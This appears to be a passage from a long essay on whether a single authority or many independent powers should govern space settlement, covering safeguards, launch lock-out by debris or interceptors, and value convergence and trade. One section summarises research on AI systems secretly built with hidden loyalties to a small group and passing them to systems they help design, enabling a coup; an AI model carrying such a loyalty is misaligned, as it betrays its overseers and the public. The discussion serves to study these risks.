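Waiting to install updates could prevent some of these failures. Suppose the home system sends out an update at the speed of light, and guards at Proxima Centauri install it as soon as it arrives. If it fails immediately, the news reaches home eight and a half years after the update left. A warning sent from home at that moment would reach every other star eight and a half years after the update did. If all the other guards waited twenty years before installing an update, the warning would arrive in time even if the failure took eleven years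 to appear.

The delay would not help with flaws that were present from the beginning or that took centuries to show. Building several types of guard would, because one flaw would be less likely to affect them all. But guards with different designs might interpret their orders differently and eventually fight one another. The authority would have to accept either some risk of disagreement or some risk of failing everywhere at once.

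### How an authority could cause suffering on a vast scale

The most obvious risk is cruelty. A ruler might enjoy hurting people or, like the regimes that Caplan describes, use terror to remake them. Digital minds would be especially vulnerable. The older 80,000 Hours page suggests that a regime could control simulated people by resetting the simulation to a point before its leaders lost power. The victims could not escape, and the regime could undo even a successful revolt.

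A ruler who believed in justice could still cause enormous suffering through retribution. Human prisoners eventually die, but an authority could keep a digital mind running for as long as the sentence lasted under its laws. Ten thousand star systems with ten billion inhabitants each would contain 100 trillion people. If the sentence were a year for each person endangered, someone who endangered them all by trying to trigger vacuum decay would be punished for 100 trillion years. That is more than ten times as long as all human lives so far put together. The authority could also punish many copies of the criminal's mind, on the grounds that each one remembered committing the crime.

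An authority could cause suffering through indifference, without being motivated by hatred or a theory of justice. For example, it might test its guards by simulating rebellions with realistic people. If those people were conscious, they would feel real terror. A million tests a year in each of ten thousand systems, with a thousand people in each test, would frighten ten trillion people every year. The authority might never ask whether they could feel anything, because their suffering would not affect the results.

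Indifference is probably the most likely of these causes, because almost any large project could produce suffering as a side effect. Rulers who neither wanted that suffering nor found it useful might still allow it if they thought preventing it would take too many resources.

A single authority could also prevent more suffering than any other arrangement. If ten thousand independent powers each held one star system and 1 per cent of them tortured their inhabitants, a hundred systems would suffer and the other powers might be unable to help. An authority could ban torture in every system. But if the authority itself tortured its inhabitants, all ten thousand would suffer.

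### Whether the authority could bind itself

A safeguard can make a single authority safer without making it safer than having no authority. The LessWrong post argues that showing an open world government is safer than a secretive one does not show that either is safer than having no world government. If independent powers would together run a 1 per cent risk per century, a safeguard that cut the authority's own risk from 20 to 5 per cent would still leave the authority more dangerous than the independent powers, while one that cut it from 2 to 0.5 per cent would make the authority safer.

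All the usual safeguards face the same problem, because an authority that can defeat everyone else can also ignore its own promises. It can bind itself only by giving something else the power to stop it, and whatever holds that power is then at least partly in charge.

**Internal democracy.** Elections can remove a bad government only if the guards obey the result. Finnveden and colleagues' proposal could ensure this, since machines that enforced democratic decisions would not keep a defeated government in power. Such machines could make a democracy permanent as well as a tyranny. But voters can choose badly. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that a world government would make voter ignorance worse, and that people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet" by moving to another country. In a galactic federation, people could still move between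 settlements to escape local laws, but not laws that applied everywhere.

Dividing power between several branches would make it harder for any one of them to become a tyrant. But each branch would need enough force to resist the others, and a serious disagreement could then become a civil war fought with the authority's own weapons. If only one branch commanded the guards, the division would depend on that branch choosing to respect it.

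**Limited mandates.** An authority could promise to act only to prevent galaxy-wide catastrophes, but it would decide for itself what counted as a step towards one. It could gradually extend its mandate from giant colliders to dangerous research, and then to dangerous opinions. A physical limit on its powers would be more reliable than a promise. For example, guards that could only disable giant colliders would be of little use to a tyrant, but they also could not respond to new dangers.

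**Expiry dates.** An authority could be designed to dissolve after a thousand years unless its subjects renewed it. If this worked, humanity might eventually recover from even a terrible authority. But human governments often extend such deadlines. The United States Congress set several of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of those permanent in 2006. The deadline would be harder to extend if the authority relied on machines that dismantled themselves on a fixed date, although a government with a thousand years to prepare might build replacements.

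If the authority did expire on schedule, the original danger would also return. If ten thousand newly independent powers together ran a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe per century, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 50 per cent after about 6,900 years. Settlements that knew the expiry date might start arming before it. An expiry date therefore makes most sense if the authority can first make independence safer, for example by helping every settlement build good defences.

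**Protected dissent.** Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could preserve a variety of societies, which would restore part of what Caplan thinks rival states provide. A free settlement inside the authority's territory could show everyone else a better way to live. But the authority could later stop protecting the settlement. The settlement would be secure only if it could defend itself against the authority, which could then no longer stop it from starting a galaxy-wide catastrophe. Dissent could also disappear without any change in the law if the authority used genetic screening to ensure that few people were born with a tendency to disagree.

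JordanStone's back door would end astronomical suffering by destroying the galaxy, because some futures might be worse than destruction. If the government controlled the back door, a cruel government would never use it. Giving that control to anyone else would let them destroy the galaxy. An automatic trigger could go off by mistake, and even a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per century would add up to about a 1 per cent chance of destroying the galaxy over a million years.

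A milder version would disable the guards instead of destroying the galaxy. The people in each settlement could then try to free themselves, and a false alarm would not immediately kill anyone. But a settlement that wanted to build a forbidden weapon would have a strong reason to set off the alarm.

### Easy to correct, easy to capture

Making an authority easier to correct also makes it easier to capture or dissolve, because conspirators can misuse the same powers that reformers need to repair a bad constitution.

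Suppose three guardians control changes to the constitution. Each has a 1 per cent chance of falling under the control of conspirators, and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a change that is badly needed. If these chances are independent, the number of votes required has opposite effects on the two risks:

| Votes required | Conspirators can change the constitution | A needed correction fails |
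|---|---|---|
| One of three | 3% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |

Adding guardians can reduce both risks. With five guardians and three votes required, conspirators would succeed about 0.001 per cent of the time and a needed correction would fail about 0.1 per cent of the time. This makes the dilemma less severe if the guardians are independent. But a single authority would struggle to keep them independent, because it might educate them all, supply their information or build them to the same design. Adding more guardians would not help against a flaw they all shared.

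Guardians at different stars would be more independent, but if they lived a hundred light-years apart, exchanging a proposal and a reply would take two hundred years. A civilisation that expected to last for millions of years might accept that delay, but people living under a tyranny could get no help for about eight generations.

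## How one actor could gain control of space, and the danger of the attempt

Nobody controls space today, so somebody would have to create a single authority, and the attempt could itself cause a catastrophe. States might agree to share control before anyone settles other stars. One state might conquer the rest on Earth and then expand. Or one actor might begin using space resources early and grow too fast for anyone to catch up. Each route would put different people, with different values, in charge.

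### Agreement and conquest

An agreement would have to satisfy every state strong enough to refuse it. An authority created this way would therefore probably reflect more people's values than one imposed by a conqueror. Its mandate would probably also be narrower, closer to Ord's constitution than to JordanStone's galactic government.

In the nearest precedent, the United States proposed in 1946 that an international body control atomic energy everywhere, with no veto to protect a state that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The plan failed, and by 1949 both countries had tested nuclear weapons. A state with a clear lead in space would create the same difficulty, because other states would have to trust it until the agreement took effect.

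One actor could gain control by conquest without the consent of others, but nuclear weapons make this extremely dangerous to attempt. Assadi considers whether economic growth might speed up unevenly and make one state far stronger than all the others.

Very few people might control that state. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize a state without wide cooperation, because machines would replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. A head of state could openly have military AI systems built to obey no one else. Somebody at an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to a particular person or group, and those systems might pass on that loyalty to others they helped design, including systems the army later bought. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves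 and use them to plan a coup, design weapons and break into computers.

The argument depends on armies handing over most of their work to machines that nobody else can inspect. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, building them to refuse to help with coups, and giving several institutions access to the most capable ones. Without these precautions, a coup in the leading state could give a dozen people control of everything that state later acquired in space.

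The leader might also be a company. According to CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market"*, SpaceX carries out more than five in six American launches. The economist Alessio Terzi warns in a 2026 Bennett School of Public Policy article that governments now depend on launch companies they cannot command. But a launch company's rockets and staff are on some state's territory, and that state could seize them. A company would be much harder to control once it had factories in space that needed no supplies from Earth.

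### How an early lead in space could grow

Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and some orbits offer five to seven times as much usable solar energy per square metre as the ground does. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026; Stone is the JordanStone of the forum essays) points out that industry on Earth would also eventually produce too much waste heat. An actor that could use the resources of space while keeping others away might gain what the paper calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else without effective opposition.

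The growth would come from machines that build more machines. Robots on the Moon or an asteroid could mine material for solar collectors and use the energy to run more mines and factories. If two rivals both double their industry every d years and one starts t years earlier, the leader stays 2<sup>t/d</sup> times as large as the other. With a doubling time of one year, a five-year head start makes the leader 32 times as large. If both grew at that rate until together they had claimed all the Sun's output, the leader would hold about 97 per cent. If doubling took ten years, the same head start would give it only about 59 per cent.

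Space industry will depend on rockets from Earth until it can supply itself. Terzi and colleagues project that the price of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from $3,868 in 2025 to $273 by 2040 (reported in Space Daily, 2026).

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013) that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes to every reachable galaxy. To capture that energy, machines would first dismantle Mercury and turn it into solar collectors, with each batch powering the mining for the next. This would take about 31 years. The Sun emits roughly 8 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules in six hours. Divided among about four billion galaxies, that is 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> joules each, enough to accelerate 3.7 tonnes to 99 per cent of the speed of light if the launcher lost no energy. Much of that mass would have to be fuel for braking.

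The plan relies on self-replicating machines that nobody has built. If they are possible, whoever first surrounds the Sun with a swarm of solar collectors could send out settlers almost at once. A forum post, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, suggests that the first actor to start such a swarm might gain a decisive advantage. It could get ahead by using existing space mines, by investing far more than its rivals thought sensible, or by building slowly and secretly until the swarm was too big to stop. One commenter doubted that space would add much to an actor's power, since one that could outgrow everyone else might dominate Earth without leaving it.

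A new swarm would also be fragile. In a discussion of *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a commenter argued that a cheap projectile from Earth could wreck a huge, thin structure in space. Powers on Earth would therefore have the advantage until the swarm's energy far exceeded theirs. To get through that period, the leader would have to keep rivals from attacking the swarm or building their own.

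### Blocking orbit with debris

One way to keep rivals on the ground would be to fill low Earth orbit with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse, calculates the expected number of fatal collisions per launch as

nσvT,

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per unit volume, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is the speed of the fragments relative to it, and T is the time it spends among them. The chance of getting through is e<sup>−nσvT</sup>. A rocket crosses the most crowded altitudes in about 500 seconds, so today it faces only about one fatal collision in two million launches.

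| Debris in low orbit | Expected fatal collisions per launch | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.0000005 | almost 100% |
| After a very bad accidental chain reaction of collisions | 0.25 | 78% |
| 60,000 tonnes of pellets released on purpose | 10 | 0.005% |
| 600,000 tonnes of pellets released on purpose | 100 | effectively zero |

(Moorhouse gives tonnages ten times lower for the last two rows, apparently because of an error in converting kilograms to tons.) Sixty thousand tonnes is about four times the mass of everything now in orbit, and launching it at $1,000 a kilogram would cost $60 billion. The calculation assumes that the pellets are a millimetre across and that every one is fatal. Moorhouse expects the real requirement to be 10 to 1,000 times greater.

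Shielding would make the strategy even harder. A thin outer sheet can shatter a fast pellet into a cloud of particles that a thicker wall behind it absorbs. If shields stopped 99 per cent of otherwise fatal impacts, a rocket would have a 90 per cent chance of getting through the 60,000 tonnes.

Anyone who tried this would also have to launch the debris before other states intervened. Launch sites are hard to hide and easy to sabotage, and rivals could rush to launch their own spacecraft before the debris blocked their way. Those craft would only need to delay the leader's industry, not establish an independent one. Moorhouse points out that an actor strong enough to withstand everyone else's response could probably have conquered Earth directly.

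A base on the Moon would be harder to attack, and escaping the Moon's gravity takes less than a tenth of the energy it takes to reach low orbit from Earth. But loose rock thrown from the Moon would swing past Earth and out again unless something slowed it down. Braking in the upper atmosphere would take three to six months of repeated passes, and most of the rock would burn up or stay in the wrong orbit. In *Could space debris block access to outer space?*, a discussion of the work on LessWrong, Moorhouse says debris is more likely to promote conflict than to trap civilisation on Earth.

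### Locking rivals out

Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse compare two more practical strategies. One is a soft lock-out, in which the leader takes the best orbits, radio frequencies and lunar sites before anyone else can. They estimate that this would add $49–73 billion to a rival's costs on a build of about a trillion dollars. A serious competitor would pay the extra 5 to 7 per cent.

In a hard lock-out, the leader shoots down rivals' rockets as they take off. It could use space-based interceptors, satellites that ram a rocket while its engines are still burning. Stein, Lewis and Lair describe such interceptors as the most contentious part of Golden Dome, the American missile-defence programme, in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026). Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that a system for hard lock-out would cost $150–390 billion, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over twenty years, compared with an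 estimated $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome over the same period.

The interceptor system is sized for today's fixed launch sites, but rivals could build others or launch many rockets at once. Interceptors in low orbit keep moving, so only a few are ever close enough to a given site. If one in a hundred were in range at any moment and each could stop one rocket, a thousand interceptors could stop at most ten simultaneous launches from that site.

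The United States is the most likely leader. In *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), a Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the country about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once the Starship rocket is flying. That figure is a projection, and competitors are improving. China recovered an orbital rocket booster for the first time in the summer of 2026, and a Chinese company, LandSpace, recovered one in August, according to CSIS's *Space Launch Capacity and Contenders* (2026). RAND's *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* gives China about a 20 per cent chance of passing the United States in annual launches by 2030, although launch counts don't measure how much the rockets carry.

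Having 99 per cent of launch capacity would not by itself let one actor keep rivals out of space. If a few hundred tonnes of machinery could start a self-replicating industry, a rival with 1 per cent of capacity might still manage to launch that machinery. The leader's share would become decisive only if the leader also used force or grew much faster.

Parrack and Davidson write that rivals might respond to force by jamming or hacking the interceptors, blinding them with ground-based lasers, or striking the leader's launch sites. Rivals could also destroy the satellites directly or threaten war on Earth. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) considers nuclear attacks on large satellite constellations and recommends that the United States promise to retaliate for any such attack.

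Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse put the chance that a lock-out leads to a decisive advantage at about 5 per cent. They give 85 per cent to a large lead that a well-resourced rival could still close, and 10 per cent to a balance of power in space that reflects the one on Earth. These estimates are judgments, not model results, but they suggest that an early lead is more likely to produce a long, unequal contest than a singleton.

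### What space law forbids and leaves open

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits states from appropriating outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. It also gives every state free access to all areas of celestial bodies. A state that declared itself the owner of the asteroid belt, or shot down peaceful foreign rockets to keep the belt to itself, would break the treaty.

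The treaty is much less clear about resources. It does not directly address mining, as Peter Beshar observes in Kratos' *Constellations Podcast Episode 237*. Lawyers disagree about whether a ban on owning the Moon also bans owning material mined there. A 2015 American law lets citizens own the space resources they extract. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would put lunar resources under an international regime, but none of the leading space powers has joined it.

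The United States has promoted its own reading of the Outer Space Treaty through the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles from 2020. Signatories agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They may also announce "safety zones" around their operations, where others should coordinate with them to avoid interference. About sixty states had signed by the end of 2025, but China and Russia had not.

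The zones are supposed to be temporary and to respect free access. But if one country's zones covered most of the accessible ice near the lunar south pole, latecomers might have little left to use. SCSP's *Space Race in the 21st Century* argues that whoever turns lunar ice into rocket fuel could control the supply chain for deep space, and that the first permanent infrastructure would determine the rules for everyone else. An actor could likewise occupy the best orbits without claiming to own them. Phenomenal World (2026) reports that American licences for low orbit now last longer and are quicker to obtain and easier to transfer.

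The Outer Space Treaty also applies to companies through their governments, which must authorise and supervise them and are responsible for what they do in space. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional interceptors. No international police force enforces these rules, however. A state can also withdraw with one year's notice, and a leader whose industry doubled every year would grow only twofold in that time.

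### Why rivals might race or strike first

The belief that space will have one winner could be dangerous even if it is false. Everett Dolman argued in *Astropolitik* (2002) that control of Earth orbit would bring dominance on Earth. Damage's *China Hawks in Space* quotes an American professor who fears that China could block access to all of space. Chinese strategists could fear the same of the United States, with better reason, because it leads in launches.

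The simplest response is to race. In a standard economic model, each of n equal rivals has a chance of winning equal to its share of total spending. Each keeps spending until another dollar would add no more than a dollar to its expected winnings, and together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize's value. Two rivals therefore waste half the value, and ten waste 90 per cent. Rivals can also save time by skipping safety tests, so the winner might be whichever took the greatest risks with its AI systems or self-replicating machines.

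A rival that expected to lose the race might attack instead. Let q be the chance that the leader will otherwise dominate it, s the chance that a strike prevents this, and w the share of everything the rival values that a war would destroy. If the rival considers domination and a failed strike equally worthless, it gains by attacking when

s(1 − w) > 1 − q.

If q is 5 per cent, even a strike certain to succeed would not be worth a war that destroyed more than 5 per cent of what the rival valued. If q is 60 per cent, a strike with a 70 per cent chance of success would be worth a war that destroyed 40 per cent. The danger depends heavily on how high rivals think q is. The leader could reduce the danger by promising rivals a good life and a share of space, but nobody could make it keep the promise once it was dominant.

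Interceptors would make this worse, because a system that can stop a rocket carrying mining robots might also stop a nuclear missile. A rival could not tell whether the leader wanted to protect its cities, monopolise space or make its own nuclear attack safe from retaliation. The rival's best time to attack the system would be before it was finished. *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain* (McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas) notes that the intentions behind space manoeuvres can be ambiguous and that people perceive attack in space as easier than defence. Even a war confined to satellites could do enormous damage, since banks and ships depend on them, as Novelly (2026) points out in *Space war looms*.

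History suggests that rivals are more likely to race each other than to strike first. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb instead of attacking. Parrack similarly expects the United States to build the means to lock rivals out of space but refrain from using them. But four years of restraint are weak evidence about a contest whose winner might rule for millions of years.

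The fear of losing could also encourage a deal. The Forethought podcast suggests that a possible race in space might shape a bargain between the United States and China even if the race never happens. The best time to agree would be before either side knows who will win, when both would have reason to protect the loser.

### The cost of waiting

Even if every attempt to found an authority is dangerous, waiting may not be safer, because independent powers could leave for other stars first, and nobody could recall them. A one-tonne probe travelling at 10 per cent of the speed of light has about 4.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> joules of kinetic energy, roughly what the world now uses in seven hours. In a much richer solar system, a company or a religious movement might have enough energy to launch one.

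Delay also wastes resources. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* summarises Bostrom's argument that, on utilitarian assumptions, every second of delay before expansion loses a vast number of good lives. But Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. So the possible loss of control is a better reason to hurry than the lost time.

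How good a reason depends on what the independent powers would do. Suppose that founding an authority now has a 20 per cent chance of ending in ruin, while waiting a century would reduce this to 5 per cent. In the meantime there is a chance e that somebody leaves and makes a single authority impossible. If the independent powers would then have a 70 per cent chance of eventually causing a galaxy-wide catastrophe, the total risk of waiting is

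5% × (1 − e) + 70% × e.

JordanStone puts the probability that such catastrophes are possible at between 20 and 70 per cent. At 70 per cent, waiting is safer than acting now unless e is above about 23 per cent. At 20 per cent, waiting is never more dangerous, even if somebody is certain to leave. The comparison is biased towards the authority because it assumes no further risk after a successful founding.

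*The most important thing we'll ever do* gives another reason not to hurry, which is that whoever reached space first could spread their moral errors throughout the universe. A temporary ban on interstellar launches could leave time to notice some of those errors without giving anyone permanent control. States could enforce the ban most easily while every ship still had to start from Earth, where launch sites are conspicuous. Once shipyards existed throughout the asteroid belt, inspectors would have far more places to watch.

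## Whether several value systems would do better than one

A pause before settling space would help only if people used it to correct their values, or to agree to divide space so that no one's mistakes affected all of it. Because nobody knows which values are right, whether one authority or many powers would do better depends on how likely each is to find good values, and on how much of space must be governed by those values for the outcome to be good.

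### Why most futures might fall far short of the best

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that only a narrow range of futures would come close to the best that humanity could achieve. Their benchmark is a future so good that only one possible future in ten thousand would be better. A "mostly-great" future has at least half the benchmark's value, and extinction has none. They define these values by gambles, so a future has less than half the benchmark's value if a coin toss between the benchmark and extinction would be better than having that future for certain.

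By this standard, even a pleasant future could be a disappointment. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace, mostly around the Sun. Those people might still treat digital minds as property, misunderstand what makes a life go well, or never use the rest of the universe. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because MacAskill and Moorhouse count 20 billion galaxies within reach. (Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation assumed about four billion.)

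A simple model shows how one flaw could spoil an otherwise good future. In it, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, such as freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the average future is worth only 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03. The best future in a thousand is worth about 0.48, and only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach half of that. If the factors were added instead, so that success in one could make up for failure in another, nearly 70 per cent of futures would reach half the value of the best in a thousand.

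### Whether everyone would come to agree

People might reach a narrow target if they all learned where it was. Moral convergence is the idea that people with different values would come to share the same ones after enough reflection. This would be likely if some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks of them, a view called moral realism, because careful thinkers might discover those truths as they discover facts about physics. Even without such truths, some reasons might persuade anyone who understood them. Similar minds, such as human brains or copies of one AI system, could also converge because they reflect in similar ways.

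JordanStone regards convergence as one of the strongest reasons to worry less about independent settlements. If convergence cut each power's chance of choosing a galaxy-wide catastrophe from one in a million per century to one in a billion, the risk from ten thousand powers would fall from 1 per cent per century to 0.001 per cent. But convergence on the view that destroying the galaxy was the best way to end suffering would make every power dangerous.

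Convergence would make a single authority safer too. Its founders could start with terrible values and still end up with the same ones as everybody else, provided that they kept reflecting and had not already made their first values permanent. A surprising number of people who read drafts of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's sequel, thought that even a global dictator would probably converge. Convergence therefore makes the choice between the two arrangements matter less, but it does not favor either one.

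MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people's values will converge. People with very different outlooks now agree that health and wealth are good, but both help with almost any goal. Once technology has supplied plenty of both, people will have to decide what they want them for. Their disagreements could then grow, just as two walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions get further apart the longer they walk. Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the United States government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

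Even if moral realism is true, people may not converge on the same values. The correct values might seem so alien that people who learned them would not act on them. If learning them would force people to act, many might prefer not to learn them. If realism is false, people who reflect have even less reason to converge. Two people who both want to maximise pleasure could still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind should have them, and human nature seems too vague to settle such details. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think it more likely that humans, aliens and AI systems would all converge, or that almost nobody would, than that humans would converge only with one another. Identical AI systems might agree for longer, but only because they started with the same values, which could be wrong.

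Great wealth might make people more generous, since anyone who owns a galaxy can satisfy most personal wants with a tiny part of it. The evidence so far is discouraging, because billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion would earn at a 5 per cent return.

### What trade can and cannot achieve

If only a minority found the right values, it might still get most of what it wanted by trading with everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this the most likely route to a mostly-great future. How well this trade works depends on what the other groups want.

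Suppose two groups share 20 billion galaxies. The first cares only about the thousand galaxies nearest home, and the second wants as many happy lives as possible, anywhere. If they split every region equally, each group gets 500 nearby galaxies and almost ten billion distant ones, so each achieves half of what it could have achieved alone. The second group then swaps its 500 nearby galaxies for all of the first group's distant ones. The first group now has everything it wants, and the second has all but a thousand of the 20 billion galaxies. Even if the second group had started with 1 per cent of each region, it could have traded its ten nearby galaxies for almost everything far away, because the first group has no use for distant galaxies.

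Suppose instead that the first group wants as much knowledge as possible, and also doesn't care where it is produced. Every galaxy is equally suited to producing happiness or knowledge, so the groups gain nothing by swapping galaxies, and each stays at half of its maximum. They could do better only by building societies that served both aims. If such a society produced 60 per cent as much happiness as one designed for happiness alone, and 60 per cent as much knowledge as one designed for knowledge alone, both groups would gain by building it everywhere, whereas at 40 per cent both would lose.

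| What the two groups want | Share of its ideal that each achieves before trade | After the best available trade |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby galaxies; the most happiness | 50% and 50% | 100% and 99.999995% |
| The most knowledge; the most happiness | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| The same, if mixed societies are 60% as good for both | 50% and 50% | 60% and 60% |

Trade can at most double what two equal groups achieve if both want the largest total, even if a mixed society is perfect for both. Similar values can make trade harder. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have little to offer each other, but either could make a good bargain with a group that wants to protect beautiful nebulae. Groups can also gain from trade if they differ in patience or attitude to risk. A cautious group might exchange a galaxy that aliens may already occupy for a smaller but safer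 holding.

Unfortunately, the example in which trade fails may be closer to the real future. As people grow richer, they satisfy their limited wants and are left with the unlimited ones. These need not be moral. Someone might want ever more copies of themselves, or an ever larger collection of galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, such people would make up about one in a hundred of those who always want more resources. An early bargain, made while most people would still be content with modest wealth, might leave the altruists far more than a later one.

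Distance is also a reason to bargain early, because a group that gives up nearby galaxies in return for a promise about distant ones may never learn whether the other side kept its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make contracts that nobody can break. If they are right, the two groups could agree on the division before anyone left and send machines with the settlers to enforce it.

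### How threats could destroy the gains

Groups that can trade can also extort each other. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob is worse off than if Alice had never existed.

Even a few threats, if carried out, could outweigh all the gains from trade. If one galaxy of suffering cancels the good of a hundred happy galaxies, then using 1 per cent of all galaxies to carry out threats would make the whole future worse than empty space. Far less would be enough on some moral views, which count good and bad things separately and hold that each kind adds less and less as it accumulates, up to a limit. If one flourishing star system gets halfway to the upper limit, one miserable system gets halfway to the lower one. A single miserable system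 could then prevent a civilisation with 10<sup>22</sup> stars from being mostly great.

Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could gradually lose resources to people who are more willing. A common legal system might ban extortion, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that all groups would accept it or that it would last. A single ruler would have a real advantage here because it would face no threats from other powers unless it met aliens, though its own subjects would not be protected from threats.

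### Better odds or a larger share

Spreading power makes it more likely that someone with the right values holds some of it, but reduces how much that person controls. Let each possible ruler have an independent chance q of holding the right values. One ruler has those values with probability q and would then control everything. With k equal powers, the chance that at least one has them is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>,

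but each controls only 1/k of the resources. On average, the right values control a share q of the universe in both cases. With q at 1 per cent and a thousand powers, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| Measure | One ruler | A thousand equal powers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the right values control at least a thousandth of space | 1% | over 99.99% |
| Chance that they control more than half | 1% | effectively zero |
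| Average share that they control | 1% | 1% |

Many powers are therefore better if the right values can be fulfilled with a small share of space, or if the people who hold them can get what they need by trading away little, as the group that wanted nearby galaxies could. One ruler is better if anything less than control of most of space would be nearly worthless. If value rises in proportion to resources and trade gains nothing, the two arrangements are equally good on average, though a thousand powers make a small success almost certain while one ruler offers a small chance of complete success.

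These results assume that the ruler is as likely to have good values as anyone else. A ruler who won control by force might be less likely to, and one chosen for wisdom might be more likely. The results also assume that the powers make their mistakes independently. If all thousand had the same upbringing or relied on the same AI advisers, they might be right or wrong together, and would then do no better than one ruler. Finally, the table treats every wrong set of values as worthless rather than harmful. Moorhouse explains in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that the essays left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they are unlikely. If many value systems would cause great suffering, spreading power makes it nearly certain that some of them will rule somewhere, while having a single ruler risks one of them ruling everywhere.

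MacAskill and Moorhouse count concentrated power among the main obstacles to a good future, because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor. But wide participation does not guarantee minorities a share. A majority could vote to ban whatever the minority valued most, and the minority would then have nothing to trade for.

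### Goods that everyone values a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) describes another way that many owners could do better than one. Imagine a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everybody values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations. Acting alone, they all choose the simulations. If they all agree to create flourishing civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies that they value a thousandth as much, and so is a thousand times better off by their own standards. A single owner with the same tastes would have nobody to make this agreement with, and would fill all million galaxies with simulations.

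The agreement is hard to keep because each person would rather break it while everyone else honours it. A contract that takes effect only if all million people sign fails as soon as one refuses. If 90 per cent is enough, each person can refuse and hope that enough others sign. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore prefers widely spread power under a government that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for, and warns against millions of independent states that nobody can compel to contribute.

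Different preferences would reverse the result. If everyone wanted exactly one galaxy for themselves before giving anything to others, and valued the shared good so little that even a million-fold return would not tempt them, a million owners would keep all million galaxies for themselves, while a single owner would keep one and give the other 999,999 to the shared good. If people always gave a fixed share of their wealth to moral causes, as many seem to today, neither the number of owners nor their ability to cooperate would matter.

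A single government could allow several value systems. The case for having several is strongest when many groups control resources and an authority above them enforces contracts, prevents extortion and collects taxes. That authority would have much of a singleton's power, but it would not need to decide what the resources were used for.

### Waiting until people know more

Humanity could postpone the decision instead of dividing space between today's values. Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection". Once existential risk was very low, people would spend a long time working out what was worth doing before they did anything irreversible. *Quotes about the long reflection* records MacAskill's hope that people with very different values could all accept this as a common goal. He spoke of spending tens of thousands of years this way without moving to the stars, according to *The long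 reflection as the great stagnation*.

Waiting would waste little. In a reply to Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord says the reflection should ideally last thousands of years. He has calculated that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of the future. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog suggests in *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) that, with AI doing much of the thinking, reflection might achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand.

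Dai argues that people would have to correct themselves as well as think for longer, because they are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, and care a great deal about status. Dai also fears that they might end the reflection early out of shared overconfidence. A reader of Dai's post adds that correction usually comes from other people with different blind spots. If so, the reflection needs several value systems, and an authority that allowed only one school of thought would defeat the purpose of reflecting.

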